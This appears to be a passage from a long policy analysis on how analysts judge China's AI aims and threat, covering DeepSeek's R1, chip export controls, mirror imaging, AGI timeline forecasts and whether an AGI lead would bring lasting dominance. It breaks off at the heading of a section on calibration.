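Yarhi-Milo does not judge who was right about Soviet intentions, and all three of her cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. If the pattern holds for AI, an American agency will infer China's aims from its chips and data centers, while a president just back from Beijing will infer them from how Xi Jinping talked. The two could disagree without either having considered the other's evidence. Neither kind of evidence is a very good guide to intentions. A country trying to reach AGI first would buy many chips, but so would one trying to put AI into every factory. Impressions from a meeting are also memorable, and *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter from a CIA text for analysts, warns that concrete and vivid information often has more influence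 than it deserves and that impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

### What DeepSeek's R1 proved

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone could download R1, and on tests of mathematics and coding it came close to OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built. It had trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China to stay within the American export limits of 2022. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

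Critics of the chip controls took DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had built one of the world's best models anyway. Supporters thought R1 showed that the controls were working. They said DeepSeek had been forced to economize, and noted that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. They also pointed out that Washington had banned sales of the H800 chip only in October 2023, so R1 was weak evidence about the tighter rules. Others concluded that China had caught up. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation, and some took this to mean that Chinese companies could not advance without American models to copy.

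Part of the disagreement about US chip export controls was about their purpose. If they were meant to stop China from building strong models, DeepSeek's R1 showed that they had clearly failed. If they were meant to make Chinese progress slower and more expensive, they have to be judged against the progress China would have made with unrestricted access to chips, which nobody has observed. A strong model trained on modest hardware is roughly what one would expect whether the controls were hurting and DeepSeek had adapted, or the controls hardly mattered and DeepSeek was simply good. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was therefore close to 1, and R1 should not have changed either side's view much.

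The $6 million cost figure also misled people. It covered one training run at assumed rental prices for the chips and left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had said. Many people nevertheless compared it with the entire budgets of American companies, and the figure continued to be repeated.

Later evidence on the models themselves shows that China had not caught up in January 2025. But the American lead was shrinking, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, written in July 2026 after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Some experts had put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. It was down to months by the time of R1, and by July 2026 it had "seemingly" shrunk to weeks. That last estimate was probably premature, since Epoch AI's index has never shown so small a gap. Still, anyone who continued to believe in a three-year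 lead was further from the truth than the people who panicked.

It is only partly settled how much Chinese developers depend on copying American models. When the journal *Nature* published a paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some AI-written text. Other researchers soon reproduced parts of R1's published training method on a small scale, which counts against the idea that copying alone explains R1's abilities. China's continued lag is consistent with copying, but a chip shortage could also have caused it.

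The dispute over the controls is still open for the same reason. China has much less compute than the United States and its models remain behind, as supporters of the controls would expect. But critics can point out that the models are much closer than the difference in compute might suggest. R1 did show that a Chinese company could get near the frontier without free access to American chips.

Views about chip controls also tend to come in bundles, which Jervis would treat as a warning sign. In the winter of 1939, Finns who thought granting the Soviet Union a military base would be disastrous also tended to think that Moscow would back down if Finland refused. Finns who thought a concession would do little harm expected Moscow to fight. The two beliefs were logically independent. An American official may likewise believe that Chinese AI is dangerous, that the controls slow it down and that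 they cost American companies almost nothing. All three beliefs could be true, but the official should check whether the third rests on evidence or is just convenient.

### Telling stubbornness from sound judgment

An analyst who discounts R1 because of well-founded earlier beliefs can look like one who refuses to learn. The best way to tell them apart is to ask whether the analyst said beforehand what would change the estimate. Jervis recommends that officials decide in advance what would count for and against their theories, so that they know when to be surprised. MacCoun (1998), reviewing bias in how people interpret research, similarly concludes that biased interpretations are defensible under some conditions, if people make those conditions explicit.

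Bayes' rule gives some support to this advice, because an analyst cannot expect every possible outcome to support the same belief. Suppose the believer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that China has a secret program, and that Chinese researchers would fall silent 60 percent of the time if it existed and 20 percent of the time if it did not. Silence then raises the believer's estimate to 92 percent. Continued publishing, which would happen 40 percent of the time with a program and 80 percent without one, must lower it to 67 percent. A believer who treats silence as secrecy and publishing as a cover story has stopped using evidence. In 1964, CIA analysts took open Soviet debate about AI as a sign that the regime cared about the technology. They should therefore have been ready to take a ban on such debate as a sign that the regime did not care about it.

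Some forecasts about Chinese AI meet this standard. RAND predicted that China would "likely" match American models in 2025. That forecast had a specific result and date, so people who believed it should have revised their views when it proved wrong. A supporter of chip controls could write down today that their confidence in the controls would fall from 80 percent to 50 percent if Chinese models stayed within a month of the leading American models for two years.

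A stubborn analyst can cheat by naming a test that will never be met, and even an honest analyst can do harm by choosing a poor test. Weinberger treated Gorbachev's commitment to communism as the most important sign of his intentions, and still cited it in 2002, eleven years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Jervis adds that people need to know a subject fairly well before they can state precise expectations, and few officials knew enough about AI in January 2025 to have written down what a model like R1 would mean.

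Even when nobody has made a prediction in advance, it helps to ask what each side would have said if events had gone the other way. If DeepSeek's R1 had been a poor model, supporters of the chip export controls would surely have called the policy a success, so a good R1 should count at least slightly against their view. Similarly, if critics would have blamed a poor R1 on DeepSeek's engineers rather than the chip shortage, they cannot treat a good one as proof that the controls failed.

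## Do analysts assume a rival wants what they would want?

Analysts who know little about a rival's aims often rely on mirror imaging, the assumption that the rival sees the situation, reasons and chooses as they would. The CIA has long warned its analysts about this habit, for example in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986.

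### How an assumption becomes a finding

Analysts usually have better evidence about what a rival owns than about what it wants. They fill the gap by asking what a sensible government would do in the rival's position, and they answer from experience of the government they know best, their own. The answer feels like a deduction from the rival's circumstances, so they put it in the estimate as a fact about the rival. Readers can't tell that it rests on no evidence about the rival's leaders.

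Suppose an American analyst believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate all the others. In Xi Jinping's place, this analyst would race to get there. China is buying chips and says it wants to lead in AI, so the analyst concludes that China is racing to AGI. But the reasoning works only if China's leaders hold the same belief about AGI. Say, with invented numbers, that there is a 90 percent chance China would race if its leaders saw AGI as the analyst does and a 10 percent chance if they did not, and that the analyst has no idea which is true. The chance of a race is then

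0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50

An analyst who never asks what Chinese leaders believe will report 90 percent.

Heuer's best examples concern nuclear weapons. In 1977 American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against which it could effectively use a bomb. *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of Heuer's book, notes that analysts who knew least about the country were especially likely to dismiss the evidence. South Africa went on to build six bombs. In 1998 experts expected fear of American sanctions to stop India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but it tested them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, blamed the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set."

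Both of these errors were false negatives, whereas an imagined Chinese race to AGI would be a false positive. Mirror imaging can cause either kind of error, depending on what the analyst's own side would do.

Analysts may keep an assumption about a rival's aims despite contrary reports. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that whenever specific reports of enemy preparations clashed with a general belief about what the enemy wanted, the general belief prevailed. In 1941, for instance, Americans believed that Japan would avoid war at all costs because it recognized American military superiority.

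A 2005 paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent School, which CIA analysts have since cited, lists mirror imaging among the common errors in what the agency considered its intelligence failures. Because the list covers only failures, it doesn't show how often mirror imaging gives the right answer. It probably does so fairly often, since governments want many of the same things. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but he advised them never to put much confidence in the result.

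### The call for a Manhattan Project

The AGI program proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a good test case because the commission published its evidence alongside its advice. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, all approved by all 12 members. The first is for Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI."

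The USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) covers Beijing's 2017 AI plan, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and a target of raising national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI and is paying for it, but not that it is trying to build AGI. The chapter also describes the "AI+" initiative, which suggests a different aim. Premier Li Qiang announced it in 2024 to bring digital technology into traditional industries.

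The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the whole report on the day it came out. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, he writes that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim, though he did not rule out that China was racing.

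Some of Lovely's other arguments are weaker. He is right that the 2017 plan's goal of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 (about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, by his conversion) looks like ordinary industrial growth. But Beijing wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. He also lists technical mistakes in the report, such as calling OpenAI "a closed model." These are a reason to doubt the commission's expertise in AI, but they are weak evidence of China's intentions. The most important mistake here is that the report defines AGI inconsistently, first as systems "as good as or better than" humans and then as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which makes it hard to establish that China is pursuing it.

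The commission received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence proves less than it otherwise would. The recommendation also does not depend on Helberg's claim. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, said in an interview with Axios (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. That is an argument for precaution, and someone could accept it without knowing what Beijing wants. But Kuiken also said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed." If "everyone" includes the Chinese government, he was assuming that Beijing is pursuing AGI, which needed to be shown.

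The commission's published case fits the pattern Heuer describes. It gives plenty of evidence about what China has, but its conclusion about what China wants goes beyond that evidence. Nobody outside the commission can prove that its members were mirror imaging. Helberg may have had secret information, or he may have been exaggerating.

### Gwern's reply and Hsu's correction

The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered Lovely by relaying an account from Steve Hsu, whom Gwern called a longtime China hawk. Hsu had recently met researchers, investors and officials in Beijing and Shanghai. Gwern concluded from his account that there was "no Chinese Manhattan Project." According to Gwern, the Chinese were content to let Americans go first, then copy the result a few years later and make the money, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the top.

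Gwern then asked what an American victory would achieve. If the United States reached AGI a year or two ahead, China would see that it was possible and start racing in earnest, and Washington would have to decide what to do with its short lead. Gwern compared this with the original Manhattan Project, which Americans began in order to beat Hitler to the bomb and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project.

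Hsu later corrected part of Gwern's summary. He said that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI. The people he met were confident because they expected not to fall far behind, but Gwern had made them sound more as if they didn't care and weren't trying. Hsu's evidence is limited, since it came from private conversations that he said he could not describe in detail. The correction still matters because many people who doubt that there is a race have relied on impressions like these.

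### What Beijing wants

Better evidence has appeared since 2024, and on the central government's aims, most of it supports the doubters. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI." He said they want a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services, and that the state's AI Plus program aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government. He described China as running several races at once, to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them and build them into machines such as robots and cars. Chan makes the same case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, so the article and the testimony are one analyst's view, not independent sources.

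China's official plans also emphasize using AI throughout the economy. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March, about five times as many as in the previous plan. He describes the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy by 2030," a target China could meet with models several months behind the American ones. The demographic problems he describes help explain the emphasis. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people, which gives its leaders a strong reason to want robots. An American who imagines what they would do with AI might not think of this motive.

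Beijing does have a crash program for chips. Chan told the committee that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own semiconductors, the same phrase the commission had used for AGI. Domestic companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023. The chip program shows that Beijing can concentrate money and people on a technology it considers vital. If it saw AGI the same way, it would probably make a comparable effort to help its AI laboratories, which remain short of computing power and capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned in April to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

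The chip effort doesn't rule out an AGI program, which would need chips too. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to shortages. A company that can't get enough chips will work on efficiency whatever its preferences, so the same people might make different choices if the shortages eased.

### What the companies want

Chinese AI companies are much more interested in AGI than their government seems to be. Chan's testimony names DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk of achieving it, and the subtitle of Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* contrasts tech leaders and researchers, who discuss it openly, with policymakers, who don't seem focused on a race. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* warns against treating DeepSeek as the only such laboratory. It quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), who says the first step towards AGI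 is to build a brain that can handle language and images and judge the physical world. The next is to give it hands and feet so that it can act and learn from the results.

American laboratories have relied heavily on training larger models with more chips, so Americans tend to look for enormous data centers as the sign of an AGI effort. On Zhang's theory, putting AI into robots is also a step toward AGI, which complicates the case against a race. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes AGI initiatives in that city and argues that exposing AI to real-world problems there supports China's "march to general AI." Chan would count much the same activity as adoption. A skeptic who sees robots instead of enormous data centers and concludes that nobody in China is pursuing AGI may be mirror imaging too.

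Chinese people disagree about AGI, so it is a mistake to ask what "China" wants as if the whole country held one view. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and each can cite Chinese people who support their side. An American who concluded from the DeepSeek head's statements about AGI that Beijing had decided to build it would repeat the error of the cybernetics scare, when CIA analysts mistook Soviet scientists' hopes for state policy. Founders also have their own reasons to talk about AGI, since it helps them recruit researchers and raise money.

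Whose aims matter depends on the forecast. A Chinese company could reach AGI without Beijing making it a goal, so analysts estimating when China might get there should mostly watch the companies. They need evidence about the state to judge whether Beijing would spend heavily on AGI or cut back on safety to win. A company's ambition becomes evidence about the state when the government gives the company chips, money or orders for that purpose.

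### Has Beijing changed its mind in 2026?

Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July as a sign that Beijing was raising AI from a technology priority to a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. That seems right, but a government can give AI a higher priority without making AGI its aim. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Xi used his speech to promote a new international AI organization, with 29 founding signatories and a focus on poorer countries, and again praised open source. In an approving report on the speech, the state newspaper Global Times quoted him as wanting AI to increase "the well-being of humanity" (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*), but leaders say such things whatever they are planning.

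Export limits may be a less public but more informative sign of whether China is racing. Asia Society notes reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of China's most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to stop releasing models openly. Rendall and colleagues doubted that China was racing partly because they saw no technology controls, and export limits would weaken that reason. The limits would not prove that China was racing, because Beijing might also restrict a model to keep it from foreign hackers or to protect a company's sales.

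Heuer's technique of "thinking backwards" could help here. An analyst assumes that a surprising event has happened and works out what must have come before it. For example, if Beijing announced a national AGI program in 2028, it would probably have spent the previous year moving scarce chips to a few laboratories and putting officials in charge of them, so analysts could look for those steps now.

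### Treating a rival as too different

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival is so foreign that ordinary motives don't apply to it. This mistake can itself come from projection. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* observes that when analysts call foreign behavior "irrational," they have often projected American values onto the foreigners. They expect the rival to act as they would, and when it doesn't, they conclude that it can't be reasoning at all.

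Stereotypes about a type of government can also mislead analysts. In the late 1970s, specialists on Iran assumed that an authoritarian ruler under threat would use force, and that popular protest could not topple one with loyal security services. Many of them paid too little attention to what the Shah was actually doing, and kept expecting him to crack down for months after the evidence pointed the other way.

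Similar claims about Chinese AI are common. VandeHei writes that China doesn't worry much about AI taking white-collar jobs or rogue AI destroying humanity, and that the regime mainly fears AI turning against it. That fear is plausible, but he also lists 19 percent youth unemployment among the threats to the regime's power, which makes indifference to lost jobs hard to believe. On rogue AI, Lovely cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called a July 2024 Communist Party document the clearest sign yet that safety concerns had reached the top leadership. Gwern's summary of Hsu presented Chinese science as a "mafia" culture that avoids daring research. Hsu replied that careerist groups are common in the West too, and that China pursues big breakthroughs when the benefits are obvious.

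The commission's report has a milder example, where it refers to "ostensibly private" Chinese efforts to build AI models. The phrase has some basis, since the report cites an estimate that government-related sources provide about 60 percent of the financing in China's science and technology system. But it also cites research finding that most of the state's investment funds fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. Chinese companies respond to the state, but they also want customers and profits.

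### Does Beijing mirror-image Washington?

A Chinese analyst who projected China's system onto the United States would make a matching error, reading OpenAI or Anthropic as an arm of the American government. There is little direct evidence of how common this is. Warnings from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, are suggestive, but they do not show that he thinks the companies take orders from Washington. He has named American models as a hacking risk, and in September he spoke of AI being used for "cognitive warfare against China." A model that helps hackers is dangerous to China whoever controls its maker. Some Chinese writers also study Silicon Valley's beliefs in their own right. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese writing on politics, links to a Marxist critique of accelerationism, the view that technological change should go faster.

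Chinese analysts who saw American AI companies as arms of the state could point to some evidence. Kuiken said an American AGI program would have to work through contracts with AI companies. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, as hoping for a world led by the United States. A Chinese official could easily take both as expressions of Washington's views. But a company can share a government's view of a rival, or profit from repeating it, without being under that government's control. American companies also don't always act as Washington's China hawks would like. In June 2024, while the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, an Amazon executive said the company would keep investing there and would offer generative AI to Chinese businesses.

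## How much do beliefs about AGI decide how threatening a rival looks?

Two American analysts could agree about what Beijing wants, how many chips it has and how good its laboratories are, and still disagree about how dangerous China's AI program is. One might expect AGI within 15 years while the other doubts it will come this century. Or one might think the first country to build AGI will dominate all the rest, while the other expects the advantage to fade within months.

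The fear behind much of the talk about a race is that China will reach AGI first and use it to dominate the United States for good. That requires AGI to arrive by some date (say 2040), China to commit to building it, China to get there first, and being first to bring lasting dominance. An analyst can estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply them. With invented numbers:

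arrival × commitment × getting there first × dominance

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.063, or 6.3 percent

A colleague who agrees about everything except the chance that AGI arrives in time, and puts that at 0.1, gets a very different answer:

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0105, or about 1 percent

The first analyst's estimate of this danger is six times the second's, though the two analysts agree about China. Better intelligence wouldn't do much to reconcile the two estimates. If a spy proved that Beijing had committed to AGI, they would rise to 9 percent and 1.5 percent, still a sixfold difference.

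Real disagreements are often wider, because people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect more from it. Multiplying answers of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 gives about 18 percent, while 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give 1.2 percent. This calculation also covers only one kind of danger. Chinese AI could help hackers or improve weapons without ever becoming AGI. An official might also reasonably think that even a 1 percent chance of permanent domination is too high.

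### When informed people expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the panel gave fairly distant dates for AGI under a demanding definition. The system would have to be on sale, beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would be by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

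Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. If the first analyst used 20 percent instead of 60 percent, the estimate of the danger would fall from 6.3 percent to 2.1 percent.

The experts disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If an official consults one expert, the answer may therefore depend heavily on which expert they chose.

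Some well-informed people expect AGI much sooner. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Two weeks later, he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

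Other estimates differ even more. The researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

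A person's forecast can also change a lot in a year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. An analyst who adopted their forecasts would have found China less threatening and then more threatening, even without any news from China.

Recent results favor those who expected fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics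 by 2040. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026, in 88 hours. But computers can check answers in software and mathematics, which they can't do for much professional work, so these results are weaker evidence about AGI as the panel defined it.

### Would being first bring lasting dominance?

People who see a rival's AGI as a major threat usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2024 essay that the result would be a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage." He suggested that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes this idea as possible but uncertain.

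Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that if nuclear deterrence survives, even the leader in AI will face significant limits on what it can impose on a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it will survive. In the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, and that nobody could test the plan beforehand. To put hypothetical numbers on his argument, if such an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 37 percent. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough to prevent retaliation, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons by underwater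 drone or smuggle them in.

Fearon also doubts that sudden economic growth would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the vastly richer United States.

This is a strong argument against conquest, but a country could gain a great deal without conquering anyone. Fearon acknowledges that AGI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument also depends on the weaker side adding decoys and hiding places in time. He suggests, less convincingly, that trying to define superintelligence has little value because nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

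The length of the lead matters too. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and argues that any advantage in software will be temporary. But a temporary lead can still be large if AI is improving quickly. In the explosion that Erdil considers unlikely, AI research might make ten years of progress in six months, so China's average lag of seven months would equal almost 12 years of ordinary progress. The follower could still catch up by stealing or copying the leader's work, but a lead of a few months can reasonably seem serious to someone who expects an explosion and trivial to someone who doesn't.

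Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks the greater danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would make that period long. She thinks a faster and more open path could be safer, partly because AGI could help governments predict how others will react in a crisis. Her argument requires that rivals can track each other's progress through published tests and computing use, and she admits that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects AI to do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and warns that competition at such speed leads companies to cut corners on safety. If he is right about the pace, Kreps's uncertain period will be short, but governments will have little time to arrange the openness she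 wants.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether any single invention will matter as much as both sides of this dispute suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which people had to learn to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than progress in the models does.

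On this view, a country that built AGI first would still have to rebuild factories, retrain staff and rewrite rules before it became much stronger, and its rivals would be doing the same with slightly older models. Armies face these delays too. Graylin writes that security approval for an AI model can take the American military more than a year, and cites reports that the military planned its recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model.

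Progress in 2026 challenges this view, but it shows more about what AI can do than about how quickly organizations put it to use. Unlike a proof, which is finished once a computer has checked it, a new weapon needs a production line and trained soldiers. Patel's stronger reply is that AI research may resemble mathematics more than manufacturing. Researchers can try many ideas, measure which ones improve a model and keep those, without persuading thousands of people to change how they work. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

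Narayanan had already said in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a break with past trends, for example because AI begins to improve itself. METR's finding suggests such a break is more likely than it looked in 2025. But doubling the speed of one company's research is still far short of ten years of progress in six months, and Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive.

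### Which evidence each side looks at

An analyst who expects a sprint to AGI will study the largest training runs and the best unreleased models. The United States leads in both as of late 2026, which is fairly reassuring for Washington. An analyst who expects AI to spread slowly will look at factories, offices and app stores, where the evidence is less reassuring. According to Graylin, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) accordingly urges the United States to prepare for a long competition over adoption.

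Analysts with different beliefs about AGI can agree on a fact and react to it in opposite ways. Most of the evidence on Beijing's aims suggests that it cares more about putting AI into industry than about reaching AGI. An analyst who thinks AGI will decide the competition will find this reassuring, while one who thinks industrial adoption matters more will worry that China has chosen the better strategy.

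People with different theories about AGI reasonably look for different facts, but each may stop collecting the facts that could prove them wrong. Someone who counts only robots would miss a secret training project, and someone who watches only frontier models could miss a rival getting stronger with second-best ones. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations and to spread it through the economy. Treating the competition as several races gives an agency a reason to collect both kinds of facts.

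### How a vague definition lets both sides be right

Lindsay complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map." He uses the term for a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which helps explain why he puts the chance of AGI near zero. Fearon uses it so broadly that it includes models that already exist. FutureSearch compared forecasters under one definition, that most purely cognitive labor can be automated at better quality, speed and cost. It acknowledged that this definition only loosely matched what some of them meant.

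When AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, people who expect AGI soon could say that a machine had done what the best mathematicians could not. Doubters could agree with the philosopher Toby Ord that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions of its own. Both statements are true, so both sides could feel that the result confirmed their view.

A loose definition of AGI can also distort an estimate of the threat. Suppose an analyst defines AGI as a very good office worker and gives it a 0.6 chance of arriving by 2040 and a 0.05 chance of bringing dominance if China builds it first. For AGI defined as a machine that can outwit a government, the analyst puts those chances at 0.1 and 0.5. With the other two numbers as before, the danger is about 0.6 percent under the first definition and 1 percent under the second. But an analyst who combines the 0.6 from the first definition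 with the 0.5 from the second gets 6.3 percent again, an estimate that applies to neither machine. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by fixing its definition before it asks for a date, and an intelligence agency could do the same.

### Do leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction?

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to be complacent about superintelligence because they have no experience or concrete evidence of it. They argue that this complacency could lead governments to neglect the danger of AI escaping human control, but could also make them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

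President Trump's statements in September 2026 only partly fit. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. They also cite a 14 September New York Times report, whose headline quoted him as saying that reining in AI required only a smart president. He seems relaxed about losing control of AI but eager to develop it before China does. The slogan is weak evidence that he believes in superintelligence, since "winning" could just mean selling the most chips and software.

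Chinese statements from the same month are no clearer. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned of hacking and "cognitive warfare", neither of which requires superintelligence. He may think superintelligence is fantasy, or he may have seen no reason to mention it.

Some policymakers already took AGI seriously in 2024, when the U.S.-China commission unanimously called for an AGI program. Leaders may find it easier to believe in a rival's victory than in a machine nobody can control, because they have seen countries win and lose before. If so, doubting that AI could go rogue would do little to reduce their fear of China. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND volume that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how close it actually is.

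## How well calibrated are the people who judge foreign technology?

An estimate of the danger from a rival's AI can be no better than the probabilities it uses, and most of these are personal judgments. Psychologists test such judgments by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true.

A well-calibrated person's answers can still be uninformative. If half the statements on a list are true, someone who answers "50 percent" to every one is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which are true. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, which takes account of knowledge as well as calibration. They take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the statement was true or 0 if it was false, square the result, and average the squares. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25.

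Suppose an analyst believes 100 claims about Chinese laboratories, and 75 of them are true. If the analyst gives each claim a 75 percent chance, the score is

0.75 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.75 − 0)² ≈ 0.19

If the analyst is certain of every claim, it is

0.75 × (1 − 1)² + 0.25 × (1 − 0)² = 0.25

The analyst believes the same claims in both cases, but certainty makes the score as bad as that of someone who knows nothing.

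### A test of 1,894 officials

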